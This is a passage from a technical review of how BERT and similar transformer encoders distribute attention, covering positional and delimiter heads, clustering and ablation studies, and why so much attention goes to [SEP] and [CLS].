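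If one head had both sets of scores, the scores would add before the softmax, and the exponential would turn their sum into a product. "I" would then give 49% each to "went" and [SEP], which is the vertical plus diagonal type. [CLS] would still give 87% to the next token and only 4% to [SEP], because its positional score for [SEP] is so low. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this property to describe GPT-2's first layer, where each head has a positional profile (local, slowly decaying or uniform) that token content reweights.

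A next-token head also needs an asymmetric matrix $M$. If $M$ were symmetric, the positional term would be the same from $i$ to $j$ as from $j$ to $i$, which would favour attention to both neighbours. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) found that these matrices are more symmetric in encoders such as BERT than in decoders, and derived the difference from training on context from both sides. This fits poorly with BERT's one-sided positional heads, but the study scores whole layers, so a next-token head and a previous-token head in the same layer, as in BERT's layer 2, could offset each other.

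### Inside three of BERT's heads

In *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2*, a 2019 follow-up article, Vig looked for the source of the patterns by examining one head for each of three shapes. The extended visualisation tool shows each of the 64 numbers in a query and a key, and the products of matching pairs, which add up to the raw score. Vig calls the 64 dimensions neurons.

In layer 7, head 3, which attends to [SEP], the keys of both [SEP] tokens have a few large positive or negative values and are otherwise close to zero. The queries of the other words match them in those few dimensions. This common pattern in the queries is the shared query component of the expansion, although the tool displays only the final query and cannot separate the bias from the rest.

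Layer 0, head 0 spreads each token's attention about evenly over that token's own sentence. Two to four dimensions dominate the head's scores. In those dimensions, the query and key tend to have the same sign if their tokens are in the same sentence and opposite signs if they are not. Vig attributes the signs to the segment embeddings because the head is in the first layer.

In the next-word head (layer 2, head 0), by contrast, the products for "the" followed by "store" are positive in most of the 64 dimensions, and the dimensions that matter most change with the token's position. Vig argues that this head has to pick out one of 512 possible positions, which would be difficult with only a few dimensions, and that the information about position comes from the position embeddings.

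The circle supports this argument because, although two dimensions can hold 512 positions, the positions would be so close together that the next token's scaled score would have to be about 40,000 to beat its neighbour's by 3. The products would also be mostly positive if each query nearly copied the next token's key, since they would then be close to squares. They would look the same whether BERT uses waves or has learned each pair of positions separately, so Vig's plots do not show which it does. Vig also reads the dimensions from examples and does not switch any of them off to see whether the pattern disappears.

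### Where the account is only approximate

Layer normalisation makes the separation into terms inexact even in the first layer. Before any head receives the sum of the three embeddings, BERT normalises it, dividing by a standard deviation that differs from token to token. The weight of the position vector at place 5 therefore depends on the word there, and the score no longer depends only on the offset. Normalisation also adds the same learned vector to every token, which contributes, along with $b^Q$, to the shared part of the queries. The formula that Ke and colleagues expanded leaves out normalisation, segment embeddings and biases.

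In later layers, $x_i$ also contains what earlier layers have added. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) measured how much of the position signal survives. At every layer, they averaged the vectors at each position over many texts to isolate the part that depends only on position. In BERT this part remained large. With the overall mean removed, its norm averaged 76% to 78% of the norm of all the vectors together. It occupied only about 12 or 13 of the 768 dimensions and was nearly perpendicular to the part that depends on the text. A head in the middle of the network can therefore still use position with little interference from content. The structure may collapse in the last few layers, and the demonstration that the position part produces attention to neighbours comes from GPT-2.

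Content changes more with depth. A first-layer head can match only the identities of two tokens. BERT's direct-object head is in layer 8, where the input vectors already reflect the rest of the sentence. The expansion still holds in that layer, but $t_i M t_j^\top$ no longer describes the content part.

### What each shape passes on

Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025), in *The Geometry of BERT*, start from the same expansion and then model the finished maps as idealised matrices. Multiplying each matrix by the value vectors shows what the tokens receive:

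- A single vertical line gives every token the same value vector, so the output has rank one.
- A line exactly on the main diagonal, where each token attends to itself, returns each token's own value vector.
- A line below or above the main diagonal passes on the value vector of an earlier or later token.
- A block gives all its tokens the average of the value vectors in the block.

Bonino and colleagues assume a matrix for each pattern rather than deriving it from queries and keys, so their model describes the effect of a pattern but not its cause. Their examples come from a BERT-base model they fine-tuned to classify variants of the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, with 12-base pieces of RNA as tokens. The blocks in those maps are clusters of neighbouring pieces, not text segments. Bonino and colleagues also call a uniform map a "closed gate" that conveys no processed information, although the average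 value vector it adds need not be close to zero.

### Diagonals in models with rotary positions

Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead of adding position vectors to the input. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the score depends directly on the offset. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads with diagonal maps in three such decoders, Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Before rotation, each head's queries were nearly identical across tokens, and so were its keys, so the rotation produced almost all of the variation in the scores. Most of the diagonals persisted when the input was a string of random tokens. In BERT, a head whose queries and keys were both identical across tokens would have a uniform map. If only the queries were identical, the map would have stripes.

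Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, propose a more general rule for rotary models. If successive queries are similar and a slowly rotating component dominates the score, the map has vertical lines. If successive keys are similar too, the scores stay nearly constant along each diagonal. When queries change sharply from one token to the next, the map becomes irregular. The theorem about diagonals does not explain why one diagonal is stronger than the others, since a uniform map also has constant diagonals. The part about queries also applies to BERT, where similar queries give similar rows without any condition on rotation.

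## Do the types hold up without hand labels, and which does the model need?

Kovaleva and colleagues trained their classifier on attention maps that people had sorted by eye, so it could count the five types but could not show whether BERT's heads fall into such groups. *How Far Does BERT Look At* grouped the heads without labels. It described each head by a list of numbers, clustered the lists, and then switched off each cluster in turn to measure how much the model depended on it.

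### Clustering 384 heads by distance

The study used BERT-large and 1,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage of text. Each head has 21 features, which are shares of its attention averaged over all tokens and examples. One is the share on the current token, and four are the shares on [CLS], [SEP], commas and periods. The other 16 divide up the rest by distance. For an input of $L$ tokens, window $i$ (from 0 to 15) covers the tokens between $iL/16$ and $(i+1)L/16$ places away, in either direction:

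$$F(i) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{s=1}^{L}\;\sum_{t=iL/16}^{(i+1)L/16} \alpha_{s,\,s\pm t}$$

If the input has 160 tokens, each window is 10 tokens wide. A next-word head has nearly all its attention in the first window, while a head with uniform attention has some in every window.

The researchers then used K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to the average of its group. With four groups, the result was:

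| Cluster | Share of heads | Where the attention goes | Where the heads are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.04% | Distant tokens, little on delimiters | Early layers |
| Diagonal | 25.56% | Nearby tokens, some on delimiters | Almost all layers |
| Dense and vertical | 34.11% | Distant tokens and delimiters | Middle layers |
| Vertical | 13.28% | Mostly delimiters | Later layers |

These shares add up to 98.99%. The diagonal figure is probably a misprint for 26.56%, because the other three correspond to 100, 131 and 51 heads, which leaves 102 diagonal heads.

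The researchers repeated the clustering ten times on random halves of the data and checked how many heads always landed in the same cluster. About 96% did for the pre-trained model, and between 94% and 96% did for models fine-tuned on three tasks. A different clustering algorithm also gave similar groups. But the results were stable with three or five clusters too, so the number of types was a human judgement. The researchers chose four because a two-dimensional plot of the heads seemed to show four groups, and because people could make sense of them.

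The vertical cluster is also not fully independent of the earlier work. The researchers gave delimiters four separate features because earlier studies had found stripes there, and an algorithm using those features is likely to separate heads by how much they attend to delimiters. The features also rule out some types. None of them records segments, so a block cluster could not appear, and none records what the words are, so a grammatical head is grouped by the distance at which it usually attends. Next-word and previous-word heads fall together because the windows ignore direction. "Diagonal" is also a looser category here, since a head that spread its attention over the ten nearest words on each side would have the same window features as one that attended only to the next word.

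Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, grouped attention maps without hand-chosen features. They trained an image model to fill in hidden parts of 72 million maps from StarCoder2, a family of decoders that complete computer code. They then clustered the image model's internal summaries of new maps, separately for each head. The clusters showed diagonals and vertical lines, along with square patterns that the team had not seen described before. This is better evidence that stripes are a real type, because nothing in the method favoured them, but it comes from decoders reading Java, not BERT.

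The clusters are also evidence on whether a type belongs to a head or to a single map. In the smallest of the three StarCoder2 models, most heads produced only a few kinds of map. In the 7-billion-parameter model, many heads produced a wide variety, especially in the later layers. Averaging each head over 1,000 inputs, as the BERT-large study did, would hide that variety. Katzy and colleagues still had to look at the clusters to identify the pattern in each, and similar squares of different sizes ended up in different clusters.

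### Testing a head for several roles

Pande and colleagues kept the existing definitions but replaced labeling by eye with the statistical test described earlier, in which a head has a role if it reliably gives the relevant tokens more than three times the average weight. They applied the test to a BERT-base model that they had pre-trained themselves and then fine-tuned on four tasks. On average, 73.43% of heads met the test for the delimiter role, which covers [CLS] and [SEP], and only 9.37% had none of the four roles (local, syntactic, block and delimiter).

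The delimiter figure is far above the 13% in the vertical cluster of BERT-large, mainly because the test is much less strict. A two-segment input has three special tokens. If the input is 128 tokens long, uniform attention gives those three a total of 2.3%, and a head that consistently gives them a little over 7% counts as a delimiter head, even though more than 90% of its attention goes elsewhere.

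The cut-off of 3 was partly a judgement and partly based on the data, in which the average score was about 2.8. Pande and colleagues point out that the test results were almost always clear, with only 1.8% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.95. But with 1,000 inputs per test, the result can be clear even for a head whose true average is only slightly above or below 3, so clear results don't mean that the heads fall into sharply separate groups.

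The test does support the block type, which the distance features could not detect. Block heads overlapped only slightly with local and syntactic heads, and they were common in the first layer on all three tasks with two-segment inputs. They appeared at every depth on MRPC but were consistently present only in the first five layers on QNLI.

Delimiter heads were common in every layer except the first, and in the last three they were often the only heads with any role. However, a single "vertical" or "delimiter" label covers heads with different targets. According to *What are you sinking?* (2025), the heads of BERT and a related encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, concentrate on the opening special token in early layers and on the closing one in middle and late layers.

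### Switching off one cluster at a time

To find out which clusters matter, researchers in the BERT-large study disabled them in a model fine-tuned on SQuAD, without retraining it afterwards. In one version, they set all the attention weights of a cluster's heads to zero, so those heads added nothing. In the other, they set every weight to $1/L$, making attention uniform. The intact model's accuracy was 82.85%.

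| Cluster | Number of heads | Accuracy with heads removed | Accuracy with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42% | 53.17% |
| Dense | 100 | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Diagonal | 102 (corrected) | 4.59% | 1.27% |

Removing the vertical heads lowers the score by only 1.4 points, but making them average the whole input lowers it by almost 30. This would make sense if the heads normally add almost nothing because they put nearly all their weight on delimiters with short value vectors. Removing them would then change very little. Under uniform attention, each of the 51 heads instead adds to every token an average made up mostly of ordinary words' value vectors, which changes the input to later layers.

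The contrast therefore fits the proposal by Clark and colleagues that attention to [SEP] is a no-op. The evidence is indirect because the experiment did not measure what the heads add. The table would look much the same if a head added a substantial vector that the model can do without because other heads supply the same information.

The vertical heads look more dispensable than they are because the clusters differ in size. Removal lowers accuracy by about 0.03 points per head for the vertical and dense types, 0.07 for the mixed type and 0.77 for the diagonal type. The losses are also not additive. Once the dense and mixed heads are gone, removing the vertical heads as well lowers accuracy from 73.33% to 56.87%, a loss of 16.5 points, compared with 1.4 points when only the vertical heads are removed. At least some vertical heads seem to serve a function that the mixed heads can also serve,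 so the study's description of the vertical type as "insignificant" is too strong.

Making the dense heads' attention uniform does relatively little damage, since they already spread their weights widely. Removing the mixed heads lowers the score by 9.5 points, but making their attention uniform lowers it by 73.7. Many of these heads may add little for most tokens and something specific for a few. Uniform attention would erase the specific contribution and add an unwanted average for the other tokens.

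In a further experiment, the researchers blocked only the diagonal heads' attention to other sentences, and accuracy barely changed, at 82.29%. Blocking these heads' attention within the sentence instead reduced accuracy to 16.96%. The mixed heads matter more for connections between sentences. The model still reached 75.54% when only the mixed heads could attend to other sentences, but 10.11% when only the diagonal heads could. Question answering depends on these connections because the model has to relate the question to the passage.

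The ranking is similar in speech models. *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers* scored each head by how evenly attention is spread within its rows, how concentrated its average row is, and how close its attention stays to the main diagonal. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score. Removing the most diagonal heads hurt performance most on all three tests. Removing vertical heads hurt speaker recognition somewhat but improved identification of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

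Gopinath and Rodriguez (2024), in *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, repeated the removal test on small English and Turkish speech encoders with 36 heads each. The English model identified about 71% of phonemes correctly with all its heads and about 39% with none. Both models did far worse with only the diagonal heads removed than with no attention at all, so the remaining heads evidently did harm without the diagonal ones. The same could be true of BERT-large, whose drop to 4.59% would then reflect both the loss of the diagonal heads and the harm done by the remaining ones.

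### Disabling single heads and pruning the model

Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled heads in BERT-base models fine-tuned on seven tasks, by making the heads' attention uniform, and the effects look much milder. Disabling some heads improved performance on every task. The best gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, to 1.2 points on MRPC. The largest gain from disabling a whole layer was 3.2 points, for the first layer on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer could lower performance by up to 0.2 points.

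The 3.2-point gain on RTE is only about nine more correct answers, because the validation set has 277 examples. The single-head figures are also the best of 144 attempts on the same examples that measure the gain, and some of those attempts would come out ahead by luck. But that kind of luck doesn't explain why disabling a randomly chosen head raised the score on average on MRPC and RTE. Katzy and colleagues found something comparable in StarCoder2. They tested it on 1,000 completions it had originally got right and 1,000 it had got wrong, and removing a few heads selected for a particular task gained up to 271 correct predictions. Removing several hundred heads made the model fail completely.

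Some individual heads did matter. The models fine-tuned for STS-B and RTE both relied on head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2, which attend strongly to words that occur in both sentences. But Kovaleva and colleagues had found two heads that link words playing related roles in a described event, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any task, so a head can follow a recognisable linguistic relation without the fine-tuned model depending on it.

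Prasanna and colleagues examined this more systematically by pruning. They multiplied each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, normally set to 1, and measured the head's importance by how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the model's error on the task, responds to that switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

They repeatedly removed the least important tenth of the heads, along with some feed-forward networks, as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance. They did this five times per task, with different random starting values for the output layer, and looked at the heads that remained in all five runs.

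Surviving heads were hardly more likely than others to have heterogeneous maps. The correlation was only 0.015, or 0.025 when the maps took the length of the transformed vectors into account. If heterogeneous maps carry the linguistic information that BERT needs, most of the survivors should have had them. Compared with all 144 heads, the survivors had considerably more block and vertical maps, and many had diagonal ones.

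The image classifier's mistakes could weaken any real correlation, and so could chance, which heavily affected which heads survived pruning. Agreement between the five runs was between 0.15 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After retraining, randomly chosen sets of heads and feed-forward networks mostly did as well as the selected ones. At any stage, most heads had low importance scores, so many of them were about equally good candidates for removal.

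Vertical maps are common among the surviving heads, which is surprising because BERT-large can lose its vertical cluster with little effect on performance. The models and tasks differ, and so does the meaning of "vertical". An image classifier may give that label to BERT's direct-object head, while distance features might place the same head in the mixed cluster, whose removal hurts performance much more. Vertical maps remained common among the surviving heads on three tasks even after the adjustment for vector length, so some of these heads may contribute more than their description as no-ops suggests.

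The answer also depends on whether the rest of the model can adapt. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that studies tend to find little connection between a head's interpretability and its importance when they keep the other heads fixed, and more when they let the other heads adjust. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), by Voita and colleagues, let them adjust by training translation models further while penalising the number of active heads. Most of the remaining heads attended to neighbouring words, grammatical relations or rare words. But heads can change during such training, so the remaining heads may have had different roles before it. In speech models, for instance, *Is Smaller Always Faster?* (2022) found that the remaining heads became more diagonal as pruning went on.

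### Replacing every map with its average

Removing a head eliminates both the attention pattern it applies to all texts and the variation that depends on the particular text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, separated the two by replacing each head's attention map with a constant map, averaged over a set of texts. Tokens still exchange information, but every input gets the same attention weights. The team moved [SEP] to the same position in every input, so heavy attention to it stays in one column of the averaged map.

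They tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the later encoder DeBERTa on six tasks. They kept the pre-trained weights frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. Replacing every map lowered performance by an average of 8% of the original score. Replacing half the maps usually made little difference and sometimes improved performance, as with BERT-base. To choose that half, they let each head learn a mixture of its normal map and its average map, then replaced the maps in the heads that gave the average the most weight.

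An 8% loss sounds small, but simple classifiers can do fairly well on some of these tasks without any attention. For RoBERTa-base, Hassid and colleagues also report scores with all the heads removed:

| Task | Normal attention | Average maps | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
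| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Constant maps recover almost everything that attention contributes to labelling names and parts of speech, where the neighbouring words are often enough. They recover only a quarter of its contribution on MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences. Performance also fell more on masked word prediction, the task these models were trained on, than on the six tasks. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models are too specialised in masked word prediction to adapt to constant maps. As evidence, they report that ELECTRA, an encoder trained on a different task, lost less when tested on masked words.

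About 90% of RoBERTa-base's average maps had a diagonal pattern, and about 40% put most of their weight on [CLS] or [SEP], with some overlap between the two. The share of heads that attend by position could be lower than 90%, because related words are usually nearby, so a head that picks them out can also have a diagonal average map.

Raganato and colleagues built fixed attention patterns into a translation model from the start. They replaced all but one encoder head per layer with fixed positional patterns and lost no translation quality, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026). Their result shows what a model can learn to do with fixed attention, whereas Hassid and colleagues tested how much existing models rely on attention that varies.

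The better a model performed originally, the more it lost from constant maps, and BERT was the weakest of the three families. The results for BERT may therefore understate how much newer encoders depend on the input. No one seems to have published the same test on recent encoders such as ModernBERT, but Adler and colleagues ran a related experiment on decoders. They averaged attention by pairs of token types (how much "October" attends to "was", for example) instead of by position, and substituted the averages in three sizes of the Pythia model at different stages of training. Early in training, replacing the attention in every head made the models' predictions on real text no worse. The substitution began to hurt predictions around when the models started to continue patterns from earlier in the same text, and the harm grew as training went on.

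## How much attention goes to [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation?

Between 13% and 73% of the heads in a BERT model count as "vertical" or "delimiter" heads, depending on the definition, so these counts are a poor measure of how much attention these tokens receive. Clark and colleagues measured the amount directly on the same 1,000 Wikipedia segments they used for the positional heads. For each head, they averaged the attention from a segment's tokens to [CLS], to [SEP], and to periods and commas.

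### BERT before fine-tuning

[SEP] begins to receive a lot of attention in layer 5. In layers 6 to 10 it gets more than half of the total, at least 32 times the 1/64 it would get if attention were uniform. The other 126 tokens, including [CLS] and all the punctuation, average less than 0.4% each, about half their uniform share.

Heads in BERT's early layers attend most to [CLS], those in the middle layers to [SEP], and those in the deep layers to periods and commas. Often more than half of a head's attention goes to these tokens. The 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* less precisely describes BERT's deeper layers as giving much of their attention to [SEP] and [CLS], although [CLS] is mainly a target of the early layers.

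Punctuation needs a different baseline because a text can contain any number of periods and commas. If a 128-token segment has 12 of them, uniform attention would give them 9.4%, six times the share for [SEP]. A head that puts 40% of its attention on either category would be at about four times the baseline for punctuation, but about 26 times the baseline for [SEP].

The [SEP] tokens attend almost entirely to [SEP], which raises [SEP]'s average share of attention. In a 128-token segment, they are only two of the 128 tokens, so they can add at most 1.6 percentage points, and nearly all of the attention to [SEP] must come from other tokens. In the 19-token strawberry example, the two [SEP] tokens could add up to 10.5 points. Studies that use short sentences will therefore tend to find higher shares for [SEP], even if ordinary words behave the same way.

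Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in uncased BERT, which ignores capital letters and was trained separately. They concluded that the attention to special tokens has a systematic cause and is not an accident of one training run. Two models are a small sample, but the BERT that Pande and colleagues pre-trained also had delimiter heads at almost every depth.

### BERT after fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues measured attention to the special tokens in their seven fine-tuned models with the same length-adjusted score that they used for nouns and verbs. If an input contained several tokens of the same type, such as two [SEP] tokens or five nouns, they kept only the largest value. For a type whose tokens are at the positions in the set $T$, the score is

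$$s(T) = \max_{j \in T}\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_{ij}$$

Their heat maps of the scores, one for each of the seven tasks, all show the earlier layers attending to [CLS] and the later ones to [SEP]. Fine-tuning therefore preserves this part of the order that Clark and colleagues found. The heat maps cover only [CLS] and [SEP], so they do not show whether attention still shifts to punctuation in the deep layers.

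The small gains for nouns and direct objects after fine-tuning came on MRPC, RTE and QQP, and those for negation words came on QNLI. Taking the maximum suits Kovaleva and colleagues' question of whether any single word produces a vertical stripe, but it is less informative about nouns as a group. If ten nouns receive 2% of the attention each, together they receive 20%, but their score is 2%.

*Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019) did compare groups of tokens, using a BERT model fine-tuned to rank passages for search queries and 100 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real searches. [CLS] and [SEP] received the most attention, although an input with a query and a passage has only three such tokens. Common function words such as "the" received about as much as the remaining words. The study also describes attention as spreading over more of the sequence in deeper layers,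 which fits poorly with Clark and colleagues' finding that attention concentrates on [SEP] from layer 5 on. A more recent analysis of ranking models, *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (2025), also reports that heads attend mainly to [SEP] and [CLS] when they find nothing to match between the query and the document.

A fine-tuned BERT makes its prediction from the final vector at [CLS], so in the final layer, attention from [CLS] matters more for classification than attention from other tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues found that [CLS] attended most to [SEP] in that layer on four tasks (MRPC, SST-2, QQP and MNLI). On the other three (STS-B, RTE and QNLI), they inspected the attention maps by hand and found the largest weights on punctuation.

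Those rankings do not show how large the weights are. In pre-trained BERT, attention from [CLS] in the last layer is spread about as widely as an even split over 49 tokens, so the top token may receive only a small share. Fine-tuning may have concentrated this attention, since it changed the attention maps most in the last two layers on every task except QQP.

### Sums, averages and maxima

In the heat maps of Kovaleva and colleagues, [SEP] has higher weights on SST-2 than on any other task. SST-2 inputs are single sentences, so each has one [SEP] token instead of two. Each weight is for a single token, and on SST-2 the attention to [SEP] is not split between two tokens.

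Suppose that a head always gives 60% of its attention to [SEP]. The reported figure depends on how many [SEP] tokens there are, how the attention is divided between them, and how the researchers combine the values:

| [SEP] tokens in the input | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Two, with 30% each | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Two, with 50% and 10% | 60% | 30% | 50% |

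Clark and colleagues used the sum, so their baseline is 1/64, not 1/128. With the maximum, a head could appear to attend to [SEP] twice as strongly on SST-2 as on a sentence-pair task even if its total attention to [SEP] were the same on both.

Input length probably adds to the effect, since a single sentence is usually shorter than a pair and shorter inputs have a higher baseline of attention per token. Kovaleva and colleagues divide by input length, but this only averages each column over the rows and does not correct for the higher baseline.

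### Leaving the special tokens out

Many studies of BERT's attention look only at attention between words. Rogers and colleagues cite two from 2019, by Lin and colleagues and by Htut and colleagues, and warn that this choice is unjustified if BERT uses its attention to special tokens. Lin and colleagues found that the weights between grammatically related words were close to uniform. This result describes only how BERT divides the attention between words, which is less than half of the total in the middle layers.

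Some researchers also rescale the remaining weights so that each row sums to one again. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), which examines BERT on tasks that do not involve language, does this to make faint patterns easier to see. If token $i$ gives a share $s_i$ of its attention to the special tokens, its weight on a word $j$ becomes

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-s_i}$$

The rescaling factor can vary widely from row to row. Suppose that "the" gives 95% of its attention to special tokens and 2% to "store", while "fresh" gives 20% to special tokens and 32% to "straw". After rescaling, "store" and "straw" both have a weight of 40%, although the weight for "straw" was originally 16 times as large. Rescaling can therefore make a weak connection between words look strong when most of the attention in a row goes to special tokens.

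Rescaling leaves the order of the words within a row unchanged, so it is less of a problem for studies that use only the word with the largest weight. Clark and colleagues used only this word to calculate grammatical accuracy. They ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when choosing it, and report that this made no significant difference to the accuracy of most heads. For those heads, the chosen word must usually have received more attention than the special tokens in the rows that count towards the score. But this accuracy does not measure how much attention a head puts on [SEP] in rows where the grammatical relation is absent.

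### A BERT model trained on Java

The clearest exception to heavy special-token attention comes from program code. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma and Fard (2022) trained a BERT-base model from scratch on Java code with the comments removed. They kept both of BERT's original training tasks, and the model's 94.75% accuracy on next-sentence prediction was close to the original BERT's. When they repeated Clark and colleagues' attention measurements, attention to [CLS] and [SEP] ranged from 0 to 0.10, compared with the range of 0 to 0.6 they give for English.

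Part of the gap arises because Sharma and Fard divide each token's score by the number of times it occurs, which halves the score for [SEP] when an input contains two. Without this division, the maximum for [SEP] would be about 0.20, still far below the level in English. [CLS] occurs only once, so its low score needs no correction. The Java model therefore seems to give the special tokens less attention, though for [SEP] the difference is closer to threefold than sixfold.

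The attention goes mainly to identifiers (the names of variables, classes and functions), which score between 30% and 45% in most layers. These scores must be at least partly sums over many tokens, since ten identifiers with 30% each would add up to 300%. This makes them hard to compare with the scores for [CLS] and [SEP].

Despite its low scores, the Java model also shows some of the same patterns as English BERT. Attention to [SEP] rises between layers 4 and 6, as it does in English. In the last layer, Java's separators, such as semicolons, commas and braces, score highest. They play a similar role to the periods and commas that the deep layers of English BERT attend to. But [SEP] scores higher than [CLS] in every layer of the Java model, whereas [CLS] scores higher in the early layers of English BERT.

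This is a single model, which Sharma and Fard trained on about 165,000 pieces of code for four days on one graphics processor. Google trained the original BERT on a much larger scale, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of code from the effects of a smaller training set and shorter training.

### Encoders trained without next-sentence prediction

BERT's next-sentence task gives [CLS] and [SEP] a role, so it could be responsible for the attention they receive. One way to check is to look at RoBERTa, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019, and its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa. Both were trained to predict masked words without next-sentence prediction, but they still place special tokens at the start and end of the input.

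Heavy attention to special tokens appears in these models too. In Hassid and colleagues' averaged maps, about 40% of RoBERTa-base's heads put most of their weight on special tokens. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) also describes vertical attention to special tokens in BERT and RoBERTa. Next-sentence prediction is therefore not necessary for this pattern. It may not be sufficient either, since the Java model was trained on that task and shows much less of this attention.

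*What are you sinking?* gives more detail on XLM-RoBERTa-large, using 500 Wikipedia sentences on scientific subjects, each 6 to 50 tokens long. It identifies 77 of the model's 384 heads as specialised in a single token, which is always the start or end token. The "100%" specialisation it reports is the proportion of these 77 heads that target a special token, not a share of attention. The specialised heads are unevenly distributed across layers, and one layer has all 16 of its heads specialised.

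The same study measures how concentrated attention is by adding up the share that goes to positions above the 80th percentile. If attention were uniform, a fifth of the positions would receive about 20% of it.

| Layers | BERT-base | XLM-RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 32% | 28% |
| Layers 5–9, counting from 0 | 72% | 75% |
| Last layer | 77% | 44% |

In both models, attention is fairly diffuse in the early layers and much more concentrated a few layers later. The comparison is approximate because layers 5 to 9 are in the middle of BERT-base but in the first half of the 24-layer XLM-RoBERTa. These figures also do not measure the special tokens' share of attention, because the top fifth of a 20-token sentence is four tokens and so includes some attention to ordinary words or punctuation.

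Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, found a similar concentration in RoBERTa, where most heads need fewer than ten tokens on average to account for half of a token's attention, and much the same in BERT. In 18 of RoBERTa's heads and two of BERT's, a small group of tokens distributed their attention very differently from the rest. These included special tokens and, in RoBERTa, punctuation. This is only weak support for heavy attention to delimiters, because a token can distribute its own attention unusually without receiving much from other tokens.

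### When the habit appears during training

The evidence on when the vertical stripes form is indirect. Puccetti and colleagues studied outlier dimensions, a few of the 768 dimensions in which BERT's layer normalisation has unusually large parameters. Setting these parameters to zero in BERT-base removed the stripes from the layer 10 maps for an example sentence pair. If the stripes depend on the outliers, then knowing when the outliers become important gives a rough idea of when the stripes form.

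Puccetti and colleagues took saved copies of a BERT-base model that other researchers had retrained for two million steps. They fine-tuned each copy on MNLI and compared its accuracy with and without the outliers. Removing the outliers clearly reduced accuracy in copies saved after step 80,000, 4% of the way through training. In an earlier experiment on a smaller BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues had found that outliers emerged around step 50,000 of 250,000. The learning rate finished its initial increase at the same point, so the timing may reflect the training schedule.

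Neither experiment tracked attention to [SEP], and the stripes could have formed before the outliers had a measurable effect on accuracy. Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, show RoBERTa's attention maps after 0%, 1% and 100% of pre-training, but only as pictures. Repeating the averages of Clark and colleagues on the saved copies would show when the change happened, at least to within the 20,000 steps between the early copies.

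## What does the gradient test show about attention to [SEP]?

Clark and colleagues considered two explanations for BERT's heavy attention to [SEP]. [SEP] might hold a summary of its segment that other tokens use. Or a head might attend to [SEP] when the head has nothing to add, making the attention a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. They argued for the no-op explanation and tested it with gradients, which measure how much BERT's error changes when each attention weight changes slightly.

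### From a summary to a no-op

Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] goes to itself and the other [SEP] token. [SEP] enters the network with no information about the words around it, so it could only build a summary of its segment by attending to them, and its attention should then be spread broadly over the segment.

This makes it less likely that [SEP] holds a summary, but does not rule it out. The residual connection preserves what earlier layers added to a token, so [SEP] could pick up some context in the first few layers and keep it while attending to itself. The few percent of its attention that goes elsewhere could also add up over many heads. Clark and colleagues say only that the result makes them doubtful of the summary explanation.

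The other evidence comes from heads with a recognisable function, such as the direct-object head in layer 8 (head 8-10), where words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. The same head therefore seems to perform its function for some tokens and do nothing for the others. The summary hypothesis doesn't explain this division, because there is no obvious reason why only words outside the grammatical relation would need a summary of the segment. But this evidence comes from looking at example attention maps, not from counting how often a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply.

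Clark and colleagues put the no-op forward as speculation on the strength of these observations, and then ran the gradient test.

### What the gradient measures

The researchers computed the size of the gradient of BERT's masked word prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts the hidden words, with respect to each attention weight. They compared the gradients for attention to [SEP], to periods and commas, and to all other tokens. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] are very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] does not substantially change BERT's outputs, as the no-op proposal predicts.

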